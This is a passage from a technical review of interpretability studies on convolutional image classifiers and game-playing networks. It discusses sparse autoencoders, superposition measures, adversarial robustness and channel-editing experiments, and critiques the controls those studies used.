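The dictionary entries suggested that branches specialise. In the 5×5 branches, Bozoukov found complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or places in mixed4b and mixed4c, and features for particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in a 1×1 branch. In one circuit, entries for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both fed an entry for animal faces in mixed4c, which fed entries for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

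The measure of specialisation needs a baseline. Bozoukov treats the face entry as specialised because about 40% of its direction's length lies in the 5×5 branch. That branch has 64 of the 512 channels in mixed4c, so a direction with equal weights on every channel would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its length there. A share of 40% is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, though the shares of up to 60% for some animal entries in mixed4d are clearer evidence. Bozoukov presents the findings as examples and doesn't attempt a full classification.

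Some dictionary entries appeared to detect animals only on the left or right side of the picture. The SAE receives no coordinates, so if these entries do depend on location, the channels must carry information about it. That information might come from the zero padding around the border, or the channels might respond to something in the scene, such as an animal with empty space to its right. Moving the same animal across a plain background would help distinguish these explanations.

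### An aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, went further in testing whether dictionary entries affect a classifier's output. The June 2026 study used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% test accuracy. Its last grid has 7×7 positions and 768 channels. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on the 49 position vectors from each image, minimising

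L = MSE(ĥ, h) + 0.01 · mean(|f|)

The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on test images. Sharma doesn't report how many entries were active at each position, so this number is hard to interpret. A dictionary with 1,536 entries, two for each channel, can rebuild any position vector exactly if hundreds of entries can be active at once. The objective also leaves out the lengths of the directions, so training could have reduced the penalty by making them longer.

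Sharma ranked the entries by their average activation over their 50 strongest patches, inspected the top 100 and selected eight that looked interpretable. Their main themes included landing gear, passenger windows and the struts between the wings of biplanes. None of the eight was cleanly monosemantic. For example, entries for landing gear also responded to nearby engines. Three of the eight had top patches from only one aircraft family, so each of those could represent the part, the aircraft or a combination.

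Sharma ran two experiments to test whether the classifier depended on what these entries detected. In the first, Sharma blurred the patch where an entry was most active and compared the effect with blurring a random patch in the same image. In the second, Sharma suppressed the entry by setting it to zero, rebuilt the position vector and passed it to the classifier. The table shows the average fall in the score for the correct aircraft and how often the predicted aircraft changed. For suppressed entries, the fall is relative to a reconstruction with no entry suppressed.

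| Intervention | Fall in score | Fall in random control | Changed predictions | Changed in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3×3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress entry at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress entry everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The entries therefore mark regions that matter to the classifier, but removing just one hardly changes the result. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft's identity is spread over several features and regions. Blurring an engine, for example, removes every feature that depends on it, while suppressing one entry leaves the others in place.

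The random controls make the entries look somewhat better than they should. A random patch may contain sky or runway, so another part of the aircraft would be a fairer comparison. A random entry is probably inactive in most images, and suppressing an inactive entry changes nothing. An entry that was equally active at the same position would be a stronger control.

The dictionary entries may be rare across the whole dataset, but they are far from local in the images where they matter most. Suppressing an entry everywhere lowered the score about 14 times as much as suppressing it only at its strongest position. Because the network averages the grid directly after this layer, the effect of such a small change should be roughly proportional to the entry's total activation. If the total is 14 times the peak, the entry must be active at no fewer than 14 of the 49 positions. For the entry that responded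 to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, the ratio is about 24, which implies activity over at least about half the grid.

### Interpretable entries without packing

SAEs can recover clear features from polysemantic channels even when the layer has a dimension for each feature, as in the earlier example of fur and glass rotated across two channels. Fur at strength 1 gives the vector (0.71, 0.71). The sparsity penalty, which sums the absolute values of the entries, is 1.41 if the vector is rebuilt from entries along the channels and 1 if it is rebuilt from a single entry along the fur direction. A successful SAE would find fur and glass, which shows that sparsity can identify a rotation.

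A dictionary with more active entries than channels does not prove superposition either, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several entries. For example, if a layer represents dogs along a single direction, the SAE might learn separate entries for weak and strong dog activations. It can also learn entries for combinations such as "fur at a boundary". Superposition scores computed from SAE activations are uncertain for the same reason.

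An SAE may also miss packed features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data in which 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions and about 20 were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these three types closely matched only three of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth type, which like Bozoukov's SAEs keeps a fixed number of entries for each example, recovered 99.9% of the features.

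When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones. This is a serious problem when searching for packed features, because the theory predicts that rare features are the most likely to share dimensions.

The artificial data may be harder to decode than a typical image layer. The formula from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations implies that decoding 20 active features out of 3,200 requires a width of about 200, twice that of the artificial data. A layer with 512 channels and 30 active features would be less crowded. But the artificial features were independent, while real visual features are correlated, which should make them harder to separate.

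**Partly random dictionaries.** Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on two language models and compared them with versions that could learn less. One version fixed its directions at random values. Another started with random directions and let each turn by at most 37 degrees. A third kept the encoder's weights random, and those weights largely determined which inputs activated each entry.

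The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on common measures. Their interpretability score, which is how accurately a language model predicts an entry's activity from a short description, was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at finding a named concept with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the network's features.

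Random directions are still not as good as learned ones. The version that came closest overall could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees, which lets a learned component make up as much as 60% of a direction's length. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, like that of one of the models, typically overlap by only 2%. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Finding a concept with one entry was less affected, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a concept by chance.

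Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and these scores come from language models. But the image studies rely heavily on entries whose active examples look coherent as evidence, and the restricted SAEs could also produce such entries.

### What the image studies controlled for

| Study | Controls used | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton, early layers | examples at ten activation levels, artificial curves, three penalties for the double curve, a new SAE on all branches of mixed3b | random dictionary, untrained network, repeated training, interventions on entries |
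| Bozoukov, middle layers | examples at several activation levels, circuits between layers | random dictionary, untrained network, repeated training, baseline for branch shares |
| Sharma, last layer | random patches, random entries, reconstruction without suppression | random dictionary, untrained network, repeated training, equally active entries |

Gorton's artificial curves are the best evidence that particular entries respond to what their labels describe, because a researcher can change a curve's angle and leave everything else the same. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue for using controlled experiments as well as example images. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), the usual method of showing the images or patches that most activate an entry works only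 for features confined to a small area. Even in a convolutional network, the cause of an activation may lie well outside the displayed patch, because receptive fields in deep layers are large.

Three controls are missing. An SAE with random directions would show how many entries look interpretable just because the dictionary is large. An SAE on an untrained copy of the network would show how many reflect the images and the architecture without any learning. Repeating the training from different starting values would identify entries that depend on chance. Barez and colleagues list this dependence among the known problems of SAEs.

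None of these would distinguish packing from a rotation. A researcher could test for the difference by constructing artificial position vectors from exactly 512 perpendicular features, with roughly the same rarity and correlations as the entries found in the real layer, and training the same SAE on them. If the SAE returned 2,000 active entries, finding 2,000 in the real layer would be no evidence of superposition. If it returned about 512, the larger number in the real layer would be harder to explain without packing, especially if the additional entries reappeared across training runs and each had its own effect on the network's output.

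## Measuring superposition and changing it by training

The number of active entries in a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of features in a layer, because it grows with the size of the dictionary. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) instead used a weighted count, in which entries with little total activation add little. They also changed how networks were trained and measured how the count changed.

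### An effective number of features

Bereska and colleagues train an SAE on a layer with N channels or neurons and add up each entry's activation over all samples. Entry i's share of the total is p_i, which is different from an activation probability. The effective number of features F and the superposition measure ψ are

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

ψ = F / N

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. D entries with equal shares give F = D, and F approaches 1 as one entry's share approaches 1. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons that would hold the same features without interference, so they count ψ above 1 as superposition.

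Suppose an SAE with four entries describes a layer with two channels, and the entries' total activations are 80, 40, 20 and 20. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so

F = exp(0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260) = 3.36

and ψ = 3.36/2 = 1.68. Equal shares would give F = 4 and ψ = 2. If one entry had 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F would be 1.18 and ψ only 0.59.

In this last case, two channels may still hold four recoverable features, although ψ is below 1. Four features need four dimensions to avoid all interference, even if three of them are rarely active, so F isn't literally the number of neurons required. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, the ones theory expects to share channels. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 entries were active at some point, but F was 5,600.

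ψ also doesn't test whether features can be recovered. Shi and colleagues propose a measure that does, the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder of a given type can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For two rare features stored as opposites in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed. It is 0 for linear decoders if they must explain more than half of each feature's variance. But calculating it requires the feature directions, so it can't replace ψ for a trained image network.

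### What counts as a sample in a convolutional layer

For convolutional layers, Bereska and colleagues treat each position vector as a sample, so N is the number of channels. They add up each entry's activation over all images and positions.

This choice gives more weight to features that cover a large area. Suppose ten features appear in equally many images and are equally strong, but one covers 78 positions and the other nine cover two each. The large feature has 81% of the activation and each small one has 2%, so F is 2.4. If each feature counted once per image, using the maximum of its map, F would be 10.

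An SAE trained on pooled activations would be affected by the collisions that pooling creates. One trained on flattened blocks might need up to 196 entries for a single local feature, and N would rise from 512 to 100,352. Values of ψ from the three methods therefore aren't comparable.

The background may also affect the count. The SAEs in this study have no constant term in their reconstruction, so dictionary entries also have to rebuild the values that channels take on an empty background. Many positions in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are black. An entry that is weakly active at all of them could account for a large share of the activation and reduce F, even if the layer stores the digits in the same way.

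### How well the measure works

Bereska and colleagues tested ψ on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, with activation probabilities from 0.001 to 0.999. For each model, they calculated a reference value from the weights, then trained an SAE with 40 entries on 10,000 activation vectors and calculated ψ from its activations. The two values correlated at 0.94. An alternative based on the size of the SAE's weights gave values of 0.1 to 0.7, where the correct range was 1 to 4.

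The correlation shows that ψ ranks these models well, but it would be just as high if every value of ψ were double the true value. The models also ranged from almost no sparsity to extreme sparsity, which makes them easier to rank than two similar layers of an image network.

F also depends on the penalty λ. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a logic task, F stopped growing with dictionary size when λ was 0.1 or 1. At λ = 0.01 it kept growing because the SAE split features into finer parts. At λ = 10 most features disappeared. The right penalty also depends on the size of the activations. Because the penalty removes weak features, a network with larger activations can have a higher F without having more features.

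Bereska and colleagues call ψ a proxy for representational complexity and recommend using it to compare networks measured with the same settings. The measure also assumes that entries contribute independently, so if an SAE splits one feature into two entries that always occur together, F counts them separately.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, which encourages a network to store each feature in several neurons. According to Bereska and colleagues, Marshall and Kirchner showed in 2024 that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. If polysemanticity and superposition were the same thing, dropout should raise ψ.

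Bereska and colleagues found the opposite in small fully connected networks trained on the same logic task. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, F fell by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that redundant copies leave room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have learned less. They did not vary dropout in a convolutional network. The effect there might depend on whether dropout removes single values or whole channel maps, since neighbouring positions carry similar information.

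### Why interference might help an attacker

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could make such changes effective. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and an input activates each of those at strength 0.1. If the overlaps have random signs, the interference mostly cancels, typically leaving about 0.05. An attacker who chooses which features to raise and which to lower can increase it to 0.5.

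Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the number of features per dimension rose, but they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause and may be the main one. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features, 20 dimensions and activation probabilities from 0.1 to 1. Models with more features per dimension were again more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the models stored features as opposites.

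They also tested the reverse effect with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with correct answers to the training data. At the same activation probability, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models, average interference was about half as large after adversarial training.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced the reduction in toy models and found that adversarially trained models dropped more features. Less superposition can therefore mean that a model represents fewer features, which would fit the loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs that often comes with adversarial training.

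### Robust ImageNet classifiers

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 image classifiers that Salman and colleagues published in 2020. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against attacks of increasing size. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations from the four main stages of each network and trained SAEs on them, keeping only the 8, 16 or 32 largest entries. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition in those networks, because a layer with more features packed into it should be harder to reconstruct from a few entries.

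They couldn't think of another explanation for the lower error, but a layer can also become easier to rebuild because fewer features are active at once. If 32 features with perpendicular directions are all active, an SAE that keeps eight entries has to leave out most of them, even though there is no superposition. If adversarial training reduced the number of active features to eight, the error would fall sharply without any change in packing.

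There is also some doubt about which network the results describe. The paper lists widths of 256 to 2,048 channels for the four stages, which match a ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.

In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis counted the active SAE entries in clean and attacked images. With an attack that adjusts the image over many steps, the average rose from 36 to 40 in the first layer and from 126 to 351 in the last stage. With a single-step attack, the last stage's average was almost unchanged at 128. They expected an increase because an attack that uses interference should activate many features slightly. But an SAE may also use more entries for any unusual activation vector, so random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

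### When adversarial training raises the count

If adversarial training worked mainly by reducing superposition, ψ should fall in every network. Bereska and colleagues tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained fully connected networks, networks with one or two convolutional layers, and ResNet-18s of several widths. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they varied the number of classes and raised the attack strength ε from 0 to 0.3. They trained a separate SAE for each layer, with four entries per channel and λ = 0.1, and measured F on clean and attacked images.

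| Network | Task | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 2 classes | rises, up to double |
| Small networks | 3 classes | rises at ε = 0.1, falls below the start by ε = 0.3 |
| Small networks | 10 classes | falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One convolutional layer, 8 filters | 2 to 10 classes | falls |
| One convolutional layer, 64 filters | 2 to 10 classes | rises |
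| ResNet-18, early layers | CIFAR-10 | falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, last two stages | CIFAR-10 | rises up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at quarter width | CIFAR-10 | smaller fall in early layers, no rise in late ones |

The effect shifted towards a decrease on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets. In ResNet-18, the average change across layers was more positive in wider networks.

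Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In their account, a wide network with an easy task has room for additional features that help it resist attacks, while a narrow network with a hard task has to give up features that attackers can exploit. This explanation fits most of the results, but the experiments didn't identify the additional features or show that they provide any defence. Some results don't fit. For example, fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

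F can also rise without any new features. If adversarial training spread the activation more evenly over four existing entries, F could rise from 1.2 to 4. Larger activations could also raise F, because the penalty would remove fewer weak features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations to reduce differences in scale, but the SAE settings that Bereska and colleagues list don't include this step.

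The image results are ratios to the count after ordinary training, so they don't show directly whether ψ was ever above 1. But the dictionary has four entries per channel, so ψ can't exceed 4, and a layer whose count rose fourfold must have started at 1 or below. By this measure, the late ResNet-18 layers with the largest increase had no superposition after ordinary training. That is plausible for a task with ten classes. If the last stage mainly represented the classes, with ten equally common directions in 512 channels, F would be 10 and ψ would be about 0.02, which would still be far below 1 after a fourfold rise.

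### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree about whether adversarial training generally reduces superposition, but their image results are compatible. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last stage, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes but far more than CIFAR-10's ten. Under Bereska and colleagues' explanation, adversarial training should therefore reduce superposition for ImageNet and increase it in the late layers for CIFAR-10.

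The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer with 128 channels has 32 equally strong features that are all active at every position. F is then about 32, and an SAE that keeps eight entries has a large reconstruction error. If training gives the layer 100 equally common features instead, with only one active at each position, F rises to 100 and the error falls almost to zero. Bereska and colleagues' measure would indicate more superposition and Gorton and Lewis's less, although 128 channels are enough for all the features to have perpendicular directions in both cases. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether this happens in practice.

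Both studies changed robustness in image networks and then measured a proxy for superposition. Neither changed superposition directly in an image network to test its effect on robustness, so they don't show that superposition causes adversarial examples in such networks.

### Forcing classes to share dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) forced features to overlap in image classifiers. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores, so that ten classes had to share as few as two dimensions. The weights that compute each class's score give the direction for that class, so no SAE is needed to find it. They mainly used vision transformers but repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

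To make the network mistake a truck for a car, an attack has to move the narrow layer's activations towards the car direction and away from the truck direction. If the ship direction overlaps with this movement, the ship score changes too. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the overlaps and compared the predictions with how the attack actually changed each class score. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores change by design. The table shows the ResNet-50 results for CIFAR-10.

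| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 96.6% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 96.3% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so worse classifiers don't explain the trend. The overlap of 0.12 with ten dimensions doesn't indicate a shortage of space, because ten directions spread as evenly as possible have an overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11.

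Geometry alone explains part of the rise in correlation. With a single dimension, every movement that favours the car over the truck is along the same line, so the predicted and actual side effects would correlate perfectly for any successful attack. Two dimensions give an attack little more freedom. The same applies to an experiment without a narrow layer, where stronger weight decay reduced a vision transformer's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlations show that attacks have side effects on overlapping classes, but they don't measure how much the overlap helps the attacks succeed.

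Stevinson and colleagues found that toy networks were more vulnerable to attack when classes shared dimensions. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy on attacked inputs fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

In the vision transformers, by contrast, having enough dimensions for every class did little to protect against attacks. With two dimensions for ten classes, the transformers classified 57.6% of clean images and 11.5% of attacked images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.1% on clean images but only to 13.8% on attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Interference in earlier layers could still have contributed, but the experiment measured only the overlap between class directions at the end of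 the network. In the ResNet-50, that overlap is measured after the network averages the grid, so it doesn't show whether local features share channels at individual positions.

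## Interventions on channel maps in game-playing networks

It is easier to see what a change at a single position does in a network that plays grid games from images than in an image classifier, which gives one answer for a whole picture. The game program records where every object is, so nobody has to label positions by hand. Researchers can move one object without changing the rest of the picture, or edit a channel at one square and see whether the player heads for that square. Many such games also generate new levels at random. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) explains that in the platform game CoinRun, this pushes a network to recognise objects, because memorising a few routes isn't enough.

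A piece of cheese appears in every maze, so p = 1 per image, but it occupies only one position on a 16×16 grid, so p = 1/256, or about 0.004, per position. In theory, its feature could therefore share channels with little interference. But these games contain only a few kinds of object, so sharing channels would benefit their networks less than it would a classifier with a thousand classes.

### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

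Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network with 15 convolutional layers that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese always lay near the top right corner. When it lay elsewhere, the network sometimes guided the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also described a maze network that was biased towards the top right, even without an explicit goal, and had features for walls and pathways.

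About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels on a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 values. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose positive values followed it. They then replaced these eleven maps with maps from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should affect the network's moves only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. They tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

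A second measure gave a less clear result. Averaged over all free squares in 30 mazes, the swap changed move probabilities by 1.26% with a random cheese location and by 0.88% with the same location. For eleven randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that influence behaviour unusually strongly. But a channel that depended only on the cheese location would cause no change when that location stayed the same. The eleven cheese channels must therefore also carry other information, perhaps the layout of nearby walls.

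**Redirecting the mouse.** To steer the mouse, Mini and colleagues set a single value in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated, for each target square,

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t)

where π₁ to π_t are the probabilities of the t moves on the shortest path to the target. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one value in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese from outside these channels.

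These figures aren't success rates. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of making each move on a 20-move path, it would complete the path without a detour only 0.02% of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. With 0.695, the chance would be 0.07%. Steering worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the path between the start and the top right corner.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original location. Like the weights of a flattened probe, the vector covers the whole block and doesn't transfer from one part of the grid to another.

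Mini and colleagues call the network's representation of the cheese redundant because eleven channels track it. A packed code, in which features share channels, could look similar, but identifying a feature would then require reading several channels together. Steering with channel 55 alone gives only limited support for redundancy, because real cheese normally raises this channel to about 0.6 and the edit used about nine times that value.

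An edit of that size could make up for channels that stay at rest. In the earlier code with six features on four channels, the reading for {1,2} is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Raising only channel 1 to its normal value of 1 gives a reading of 0, but raising it to 2 gives 1 and also produces false readings for {1,3} and {1,4}. A better test of redundancy would remove the eleven channels one at a time and check whether the rest, at their normal values, still guide the mouse to the cheese.

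### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that plays the game. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a 10×10 grid with one position per game square. It runs these layers three times before each move and carries their state over to the next move.

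Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled most of them. They call 59 of them path channels because together they hold the plan. Each of the simplest path channels corresponds to one direction of movement. According to the conference version of the work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), a high value at a square means that the player will push a box standing there in the channel's direction. The features in this network therefore represent future events as well as visible objects.

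To check the labels, they edited channels during 10,000 moves and counted how often the player made a chosen alternative move.

| Channels | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Player's next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Player's next move, copied to all squares | 4 | 99.7% |
| Future box movements | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future player movements | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combinations of directions | 29 | not listed |
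| Locations of objects | 8 | not listed |
| No clear meaning | 21 | not listed |

The channels for player movements score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had earlier trained linear probes on the same network. Edits along the weights of those probes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

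Those probes read the vector at one square, but about three quarters of the 96 maps were shifted by a square or two relative to the game. The vector at one position therefore mixes information about several squares, and a probe for an event at one square may need the neighbouring vectors too. This could be one reason editing labelled channels worked better.

Channels that look redundant can have different roles. Of the six channels that represent pushing a box down, three cover roughly the next 10 moves and three cover moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If the player will push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, a long-term channel holds the later push until the player has made the earlier one. Channels in different layers also help the plan spread faster, because each 3×3 filter can pass information only one square further.

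Each path channel represents a direction of movement, and the size of its value represents the strength of the plan. The weights between the short-term channels let the direction with the highest value at a square suppress the others. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed these weights in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Negative values at walls spread back along a path and weaken it, so another route can take over. Where a plan had collapsed next to a negative value, making that value positive prevented the collapse 85% of the time for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

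Some channels combine directions with opposite signs. Channel 4 of the middle layer is positive where a box will move left and negative where a box will move right. This resembles the opposite pairs in the toy model, and is possible because the state of these layers can be negative. But the same layer also has separate channels for left and right pushes, so channel 4 isn't evidence that the layer has run out of dimensions.

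The labels also leave much of the activity unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel from 17 known features, such as the locations of targets and the future moves of boxes. The predictions correlated at 0.66 with the channels for box movements, which accounts for only about 44% of the variance, and at 0.48 with the combined channels. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds because the 17 features leave out plans that the network considers and rejects, but the channels could also carry other unlabelled features.

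### One set of channels for four objects

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town describes a network that seems to use the size of a value in another way, to distinguish objects. The network has five convolutional layers and plays Heist, a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The experiment used one recorded walk through a T-shaped maze, with four versions of every frame, each showing a different object at the end of the same arm. The same channels were active for all four objects, but their average activations over the grid differed. During the walk, these averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with a correlation between objects of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The thesis concludes that the level of activation identifies the object.

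This would be magnitude coding, in which several features share one direction and differ in how far they move the position vector along it. A blue key might add w to the vector, a green key 2w and a red key 3w. If s is the distance along w, a decoder can detect the green key with

ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

which is 1 at s = 2 and 0 at s = 0, 1 and 3. No linear probe can answer the yes/no question "is this a green key?", because blue lies on one side of green and red on the other. A probe that chooses between the three keys can still be linear. It compares the scores s − 0.5, 2s − 2 and 3s − 4.5, and the highest one is always the right key. The thesis's linear probes identified the current target very accurately in these layers, which is therefore compatible with magnitude coding.

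Features packed along separate directions can each vary in strength. With magnitude coding, a red key at a third of its usual strength looks exactly like a blue one, and a blue and a green key at the same position add up to a red one. The second problem doesn't arise in Heist, because each square holds only one object. The code might also represent a single feature with several values, such as how far the game has progressed, because a lone red key normally means that the player has already collected the other two.

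**Limits of channel averages.** The parallel curves are weak evidence for magnitude coding. Suppose the average of a channel on an 8×8 grid rises from −2 to −1 as the player walks, regardless of which object is in the maze. If a blue key also raises the channel by 6.4 at its own position and no other object does, the average with a blue key is 6.4/64 = 0.1 higher at every step. The curves for blue and green keys are then parallel, although the channel detects only blue keys. High correlations are also likely because the maze and the player's moves are the same in all four versions.

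An average also can't separate the level of activation from the area it covers. In one complete game, the average of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The average would rise by the same amount if the channel stayed at −20 wherever the player still had to go and 0 elsewhere, while that area shrank from 63% to 4% of the grid. The maps in the thesis suggest a similar pattern, since strongly negative regions followed the parts of the maze that the player still had to visit and returned to near zero around each object after the player collected it. Comparing the values at the object's own position would show whether the level depends on the object.

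The thesis's next experiment placed the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks and added the same number to every value in a layer.

| Layer | Added to every value | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv4a, best offset for the gem | not listed | gem, 3% |
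| conv1a, best offset for the gem | not listed | gem, 50% |

The player could still navigate, so the offsets didn't simply break the network. But in conv4a, the levels had to be lowered to get red. If they followed the order of collection, raising them should lead from blue to green and then to red. The thesis has no confident explanation for this.

A uniform offset can also work when every object has its own channel. Suppose a channel has the value 0.5 at a green key and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer computes ReLU(h − 1), so the key has no effect. After adding 0.7 everywhere, the ReLU outputs 0.2 at the key and still outputs 0 at all other positions, so the key starts to attract the player. Steering with an offset therefore doesn't show that the objects share a direction.

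**Clearing a region.** The thesis's strongest experiment set activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The player then always went to the fourth arm, although nothing blocked the others. Clearing an arm kept the player away whichever object was there, and clearing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to do this every time. Removing one more channel from the set could lower the success rate by up to 25%, so at least some of the 13 were not redundant. Because the effect didn't depend on the object, the experiment is good evidence that these channels mark places to visit, but it doesn't support the claim that their levels identify objects.

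### What the Heist SAEs can rule out

The thesis tests whether the channels are polysemantic by training SAEs on conv3a and conv4a. If each object had its own direction, the SAEs might have learned a separate entry for each. Instead, a single entry, like a single channel, could redirect the player to several objects, depending on how high it was set. The thesis concludes that the sharing of channels between objects is a real property of the network and not polysemanticity.

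A channel that responds to three keys and a gem is polysemantic if these count as separate features, and has a single meaning if they count as one feature, "something to collect". The SAEs can't settle which definition to use, but they could in principle show whether the objects have separate directions.

The SAEs may have missed such directions because they copied the channels. As with Sharma's aircraft dictionary, copying takes only two entries per channel, one for positive values and one for negative, and these dictionaries had four. The SAEs explained nearly all of the variance, and the network played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with its own (99.6% of the original performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a). Copying would produce both results, and entries that copied channels would behave like them. The thesis trained five SAEs per layer, but this doesn't rule out copying,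 since all five could have copied the channels.

The overlap between each entry's direction and the nearest channel axis would help to show whether this happened. If most overlaps were close to 1, the SAEs would add little new information about how the layer stores objects. If the overlaps were much lower and each entry still responded to all four objects at ordinary activation levels, the case for magnitude coding would be stronger.

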